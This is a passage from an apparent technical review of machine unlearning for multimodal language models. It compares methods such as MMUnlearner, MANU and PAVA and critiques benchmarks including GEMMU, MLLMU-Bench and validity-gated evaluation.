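- A private person who wants their data erased needs whole-concept removal. Removing only the link to Lena's face wouldn't give her what she asked for.
- A politician may object to a model that identifies people from photographs. Association removal suits this request, because the public still has good reason to ask what the politician did in office.
- For a copyrighted character, it depends on the complaint. If it concerns the use of pictures in training, association removal may be enough. If the model can recite passages from the books, the text knowledge matters too, and failing to recognize the character in a drawing does nothing about it.

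These are judgments about what each person is likely to want, and a court might disagree with some of them. But they show that whether a text score is good or bad depends on the goal, since a high score is a failure for Lena and a success for the politician.

### Methods for removing the association

Li and colleagues' method, Single Image Unlearning, needs one picture of the target. They first showed a model 190 private photographs that it couldn't have seen in training, and found that it tended to give vague answers such as "man" or to invent a name. To imitate this behavior, they trained the model on data that gives the target a false name. The model then sometimes used both the real and false names for the same face, so they added a false visual description. Other training examples either state a true fact about the target in text, to preserve that knowledge, or concern different people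 and things.

A penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those it made before unlearning. It skips the words of the false name and excludes the target's real name from the comparison everywhere, because it would otherwise push the model back towards the name it is supposed to forget.

Li and colleagues built MMUBench, a benchmark with at least 50 pictures of each of 20 targets, including Donald Trump, Hello Kitty, Mario and the style of Van Gogh. In the main experiment, on LLaVA-7B with Trump as the target, their method scored 99% for forgetting on held-out examples, compared with 36% for gradient ascent and 58% for training the model to answer "I don't know". It also preserved far more of the model's general ability than gradient ascent did.

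After the forgetting, the model also failed to identify Melania Trump in a family photograph, but it recognized her when Li and colleagues cropped the picture to show her alone. They suggest it had been using the man beside her as a clue. The main metrics in MMUBench don't count how many text facts about the target survive, so they measure only half of the goal. In Yoon and colleagues' classification, giving someone a false name would also count as editing a fact rather than deleting it.

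Huo and colleagues' method, MMUnlearner, works on individual weights. It takes the target data *T*, which is the image questions about the forget set, and the protected data *P*, which includes text questions about the same people and both kinds of question about everyone else. For each weight θ_i, it compares the squared gradients of the loss on the two:

$$r_i = \frac{(\partial L_T/\partial\theta_i)^2}{(\partial L_P/\partial\theta_i)^2}.$$

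A large squared gradient means a small change in the weight has a large effect on the answers. MMUnlearner applies the forgetting update only where *r*_i is at least 1. For example, a weight with squared gradients of 0.04 on the target data and 0.01 on the protected data has an *r*_i of 4, so the update changes it. If the two values were reversed, *r*_i would be 0.25 and the update would skip the weight. Training on the retain set continues as in gradient difference.

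These are Huo and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench. Every method used only image questions for training, although MMUnlearner also used text questions to choose which weights to update.

| | Forget set, image questions | Forget set, text questions | Retain set, image questions | Retain set, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% | 37.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 32.2% |
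| Gradient difference | 40.0% | 33.6% | 44.3% | 31.5% |
| NPO | 43.2% | 33.6% | 45.2% | 32.2% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% |

MMUnlearner was much better at removing recognition, but only slightly better at preserving text knowledge about the forgotten people. It did better on Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on image questions fell from 55.2% to 44.0% and accuracy on text questions only from 55.0% to 54.4%. The other three methods mostly damaged text answers, even though they had trained on images. The damage was about equal for forgotten and retained people, so the lower text scores again don't show that forgetting carried over from images to text.

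MMUnlearner does not meet Sun and colleagues' stricter standard, though it wasn't designed to. They invented 60 people and tried to make Qwen3-VL-4B forget five of them. A version of MMUnlearner that changed only the language model cut accuracy on direct questions about the five from 98.6% to 44.8%, while accuracy on the others stayed high, at 93.7%. But on questions that combined clues about relatives and other details, accuracy on the five was 75.6%, slightly higher than before unlearning.

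### Choosing neurons and layers

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduced MANU, which removes neurons instead of retraining them. It scores each neuron by how much it matters for the forget set compared with the retain set, taking modality into account, and prunes the highest-scoring ones. In the original tests on LLaVA and Idefics2, MANU was the best or second-best method overall, although gradient ascent methods sometimes removed more of the targeted knowledge while doing more damage to other knowledge.

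Later results for MANU vary widely. Ko and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers to image questions for correctness. On LLaVA, MANU cut correct answers from 72% to 50% on the forget set and from 71% to 63% on the retain set, which is fairly selective. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it cut correct answers on both sets from about 84% to 46%. Sun and colleagues found that MANU changed almost nothing on Qwen3-VL. They conclude that knowledge of a person is spread over many neurons, but it is also possible that MANU removed too few neurons from that model.

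Both MANU and MMUnlearner need a retain set. After a model's release, a developer may no longer have suitable data, and collecting more personal records to protect the model would create a new privacy risk. Ko and colleagues' method, PAVA, uses only the forget set. It changes only the feed-forward blocks in the layers where their tracing showed faces taking effect, and it applies NPO to questions about the person's identity. To preserve the model's visual ability, PAVA asks the original model about visible details in the same photographs, such as hair color and clothing, and trains the new model to give the same answers.

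On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PAVA cut correct answers from 84% to 36% on the forget set and from 83% to 75% on the retain set. Applying NPO to the whole language model lowered correct answers on the forget set only to 60% and did slightly more damage to the retain set. The choice of layers mattered, because training the same number of randomly chosen layers eliminated nearly all correct answers about everyone. On LLaVA, gradient difference with a retain set did slightly better than PAVA on both measures, so PAVA's main advantage there is that it needs less data.

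Ko and colleagues also unlearned through both modalities in turn, using text questions and then image questions on LLaVA. When both steps changed the whole language model, correct answers to image questions about forgotten people fell only from 72% to 64%, while correct answers to text questions about retained people halved, from 36% to 18%. When each step changed only the layers for its own modality, the first figure fell to 38% and the second only to 34%. Two separate edits may therefore remove a whole concept better than one edit that has to carry over to the other modality. But Ko and colleagues ran this test only on a subset of MLLMU-Bench, so the result may not extend to knowledge from a model's original training.

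## Do good benchmark scores show that the knowledge is gone?

Most results so far come from models trained on information about invented people shortly before unlearning. In October 2026, Chew and colleagues released GEMMU, a benchmark of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that were already covered in the models' original training. Each has five pictures for unlearning and ten more for testing, with reworded test questions. Chew and colleagues tried nine methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using LoRA, and tuned each method separately.

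They designed it to address three problems they see in earlier work: researchers often test models on the examples used for unlearning, choose facts the models have only just learned, and give every method the same settings.

### Testing on the examples used for unlearning

A password is always the same string, so it may be enough to check that a model no longer produces it. But Tokyo Tower looks different in every photograph, so a fair test needs new photographs. Chew and colleagues compared unlearning with images and unlearning with text alone, using the same data and settings, and found a much larger gap between training and test results with images.

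Retention scores have the same problem. Gradient difference, for example, trains on the retain set during unlearning, so a test on those examples partly measures what the model was just trained on. MLLMU-Bench has held-out examples for the people in the forget set but not for those in the retain set, and CLEAR has none for either.

### Facts the model has only just learned

Chew and colleagues tested whether new facts are easier to remove by comparing real faces with CLEAR's invented authors, and real landmarks with invented ones. In both models, with NPO at identical settings, performance fell sharply on the invented subjects in the first pass through the data and much more slowly on the real ones. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods forgot very little and others broke the model.

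They also give a mathematical argument that removing pre-trained knowledge must damage other knowledge. Suppose a developer needs to lower the model's score on the target by at least γ. Under their assumptions, the score on retained knowledge must then fall by at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}.$$

The argument rests on three assumptions about what happens as the weights move away from their original values:

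- The target score changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. To lower it by γ, the weights must therefore move at least γ/*K*.
- The retained score starts to improve by at most ε₀ per unit of distance, whatever the direction. This treats the original model as already close to its best on retained knowledge.
- The curve bends downwards in every direction. The retained score ends up below a straight-line forecast by at least μ/2 times the square of the distance.

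The last effect must also outweigh the possible improvement at the distance needed for forgetting, which requires ε₀ to be less than μγ/2*K*.

With *K* = 1, μ = 2, γ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.1, the weights must move at least 0.5. At that distance, the retained score loses at least 0.25 to the downward bend and gains at most 0.05, so it falls by at least 0.20 overall. The minimum drop grows with distance, reaching 0.90 at a distance of 1.

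Chew and colleagues call the third assumption strong. It nearly assumes the conclusion, since it implies that any large enough change to the weights harms retained knowledge. A neural network's weights can usually move in many directions with little effect on its answers, but the assumption rules this out.

They point out that a developer can remove fine-tuned knowledge without harming the model by restoring the weights from before fine-tuning. But that would also delete what the model had learned about the invented people in the retain set. The proof does not count this as harm because it compares the result with the model before fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof that pre-trained knowledge is harder to remove.

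### The same settings for every method

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When both methods used a rate of 0.00001 on LLaVA, RMU clearly beat KL minimization, which seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL minimization beat RMU by a wide margin. A benchmark that used one learning rate for both methods could therefore have ranked either one higher, depending on the rate chosen.

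Chew and colleagues therefore searched for good settings for each method using only the training examples. On LLaVA, the chosen learning rates ranged from 0.000001 for gradient ascent to 0.0002 for "I don't know" tuning.

The search for learning rates may still have been too narrow. On each model, six of the eight chosen rates were at one end of the range tried. (MANU, the ninth method, has no learning rate.) KL minimization only lowered Qwen's accuracy on image questions about the forget set from 88.82% to 88.81%. The highest rate tried for it on Qwen was 0.00002, less than half the rate that worked on LLaVA, so a higher rate might have worked on Qwen too.

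### A different ranking, with its own problems

Chew and colleagues rank the methods by average retain score minus average forget score on the test examples. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen. SCRUB came first on Qwen and fourth on LLaVA. MANU, which had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, came sixth and fifth. NPO came last on both, although they seem to have run it without the retain loss that Zhang and colleagues used in their best results.

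These are the multiple-choice results for Qwen:

| | Forget set, image questions | Forget set, text questions | Retain set, image questions | Retain set, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.82% | 86.32% | 86.69% | 85.25% |
| Gradient difference | 13.91% | 31.10% | 56.70% | 68.09% |
| SCRUB | 3.07% | 41.22% | 84.11% | 87.04% |
| RMU | 2.48% | 83.91% | 84.34% | 85.28% |
| MANU | 49.65% | 35.62% | 76.31% | 65.08% |

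RMU came only fourth on Qwen because the ranking counts surviving text knowledge as a failure. For association removal, its result looks close to ideal, because the model stopped answering from pictures and kept nearly everything else. Gradient difference removed more of the whole concept, but it lowered scores on image questions about retained concepts by 30 points.

The lowest forget scores are also well below chance. The printed questions have four options, so a model without the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing. RMU's 2.48% suggests that the model is avoiding the right option or failing to give a usable answer, and either would improve its ranking. GEMMU has no retrained reference model to show what the score should be, because producing one would mean repeating the original training without the forgotten concepts.

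Some methods also scored higher on retain questions than the original model. On LLaVA, "I don't know" tuning raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank image questions from 40.38% to 87.80%. Unlearning shouldn't teach a model anything, so the gains probably came from training on the retain set, which taught the model the expected answer format and perhaps some of the facts, since the test questions ask for the same facts in new words.

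Training on the retain set during unlearning could affect the ranking. After gradient difference, LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about retained concepts fell from 72.29% to 48.49%, but gains on the other formats raised its average retain score, which the ranking uses, from 56.8 to 62.6. Giving the original model the same training on the retain set, without any unlearning, would make the comparison fairer.

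Chew and colleagues conclude that no method solves the problem, and the results support that for whole-concept removal.

### Can the metrics detect the knowledge?

A low score is evidence of forgetting only if the metric gives a high score when the knowledge is present. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, checked this for 13 metrics by training many copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B on versions of MLLMU-Bench. They trained some copies on the correct facts about the forget set, in the original or new wording. They trained others on facts about the retained people, either alone or together with false answers or unrelated celebrity biographies.

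The detection score in the table is the probability that a metric is higher for a randomly chosen model that learned the facts than for one that didn't. A metric no better than chance would score 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a metric's finding of successful forgetting still held after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and after retraining on the forgotten facts. For retraining, they compared the unlearned model with one that had never learned the facts. If the unlearned model learned them much faster, the metric had probably overstated the forgetting. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so a single low value pulls it down.

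| | Detection | Stability under quantization | Stability under retraining | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.604 | 0.978 | 0.930 | 0.740 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.626 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.766 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.896 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.921 |
| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.900 | 0.727 | 0.888 |

Multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, two of the three question formats in both MLLMU-Bench and GEMMU, detected the knowledge only a little better than chance here. Their high stability is not reassuring, because a metric that barely responds to knowledge is unlikely to change much when the knowledge comes back.

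BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the correct answer, did best overall, but like ROUGE-L it can miss an answer that is wrong by one word. The KS test was best at detection. This is partly to be expected, because the test compares a model's truth ratios with those of a retrained reference model, and some of the models without the facts were trained in the same way as that reference. These results come from one model and one benchmark, so the ranking might differ on others.

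One problem is that there was little knowledge to detect. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods on MLLMU-Bench, the model trained on everyone answered 38.78% of the multiple-choice questions about the forget set correctly, and the reference model, retrained without the people in that set, answered 36.73% correctly. On held-out examples about these people, the retrained model did better than the model trained on everyone, with 40.41% against 27.35%.

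The overall scores, which combine forgetting, retained ability and resistance to attacks, have the same weakness. The model that had forgotten nothing scored 0.622, the retrained reference model 0.638, and the two highest-scoring methods 0.647. One of those two, gradient difference, had cut multiple-choice accuracy on image questions about the retain set from 36.74% to 0.85%.

### Similar scores from a different model

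A forgetting score means little if the model never memorized the forget set. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) therefore use a benchmark only if the original model beats a retrained reference model on the forget set by at least 15 percentage points. MLLMU-Bench failed this test with their training procedure, because the original model answered 18.9% of the questions correctly and the retrained one 6.2%. The threshold is their own choice, and the benchmark would have passed at 12 points. But with a gap that small, sampling error would be about as large as the differences between unlearning methods.

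They instead trained three models from the LLaVA family on multiple-choice questions from MMBench and ScienceQA, which test general visual and scientific knowledge. Each model learned 1,000 questions and then had to forget 100 of them. Along the way, Khan and colleagues found several mistakes that could ruin such an experiment without anyone noticing:

- MMBench repeats its questions with the options in different orders, so a random split puts copies of about half of the forget questions in the retain set.
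- A lenient scoring rule accepts an answer if the right letter appears anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the options, an untrained model scored 87% for the right letter and 84% for a wrong one.
- Training for only one pass through the data removed almost all the memorization, and so did an error in which words the loss covered. Both runs finished normally.

After fixing these problems, they made 234 unlearned models using six methods at three learning rates. The retrained reference models still answered 77% to 82% of the forget questions correctly because they could infer many answers from other knowledge. The right target was therefore around 80%, so a method that pushed accuracy towards zero would miss it.

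In 64 of the 234 models, accuracy on the retain set fell below 70%. Among these, models with lower accuracy on the forget set almost always had scores further from the retrained model's. At the highest learning rate on LLaVA and MMBench, ranking the methods by lowest forget accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by closeness to the retrained model.

Of the other 170 models, 132 (78%) had scores closer to the retrained model's than the original model did. But 159 (94%) were farther from the retrained model in their internal activations than the original was, so most scored more like the retrained model even though their activations had moved away from it. This doesn't prove that they still held the forgotten information. Larger edits tend to move activations more in any direction, and Khan and colleagues trained only one retrained model for each setting, so they can't show how far apart two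 retrained models would be.

They also tried membership inference, which tests whether an attacker can tell which examples a model was trained on. It was a poor guide to how close a model was to a retrained one. In one setting, it suggested that the original model had forgotten more than a model never trained on the forget set.

In a smaller experiment, Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA on several orders of the answer options, so that it would learn the content and not just the layout. Of the ScienceQA forget questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they got 25% right in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%.

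The ScienceQA result suggests that unlearning sometimes blocks an answer only in its familiar form, but the comparison with the retrained model is weak. That model missed just 18 of the 100 questions, so its 6% is about one question. Those 18 were also presumably hard, while the unlearned models may have missed easy questions that they could answer from general knowledge.

### Harder conditions

Deletion requests in practice would often concern pre-trained knowledge and would arrive over time. *PULSE* tests both conditions on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Forgetting 50 invented people lowered the model's MMBench score by at most about 10%, while forgetting 20 celebrities lowered it by over 90%. The experiments used LoRA for the invented people but apparently not for the celebrities, which may explain part of the difference. In GEMMU, where every method used LoRA, SCRUB and RMU removed real concepts from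 Qwen's image answers and kept most of its accuracy on the retained concepts.

When the model was asked to forget the 50 invented people ten at a time, it had lost almost all its general ability by the fifth request. *MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of decline with 127 real people, films, animals and other things, split into four successive requests. With gradient ascent on LLaVA-7B, the forgetting score for the first request fell from 0.38 to 0.01 by the end. The score measures how well the model refuses, and repeated unlearning had left models producing nonsense, so the drop doesn't mean the facts came back.

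Their own method avoids the decline by leaving the original weights unchanged. A second model reads each question and, if it concerns a forgotten subject, switches on a small add-on trained to refuse. Forgetting scores stayed at 0.95 or above on both LLaVA models. But the facts remain in the original weights, so this is filtering and refusal in Yoon and colleagues' terms, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the add-on.

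Knowledge can also survive in the weights after ordinary unlearning. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that current methods often hide knowledge without fully removing it, so later retraining can bring it back (*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*).

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a test that reads only the final answer can also mislead. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures that such a test would count as successful forgetting. A fact meant to be forgotten may disappear from the answer but remain in the reasoning, or the model may replace it with a different fact that nothing in the picture supports. The paper extends CLEAR and MLLMU-Bench to check the reasoning as well as the answer.
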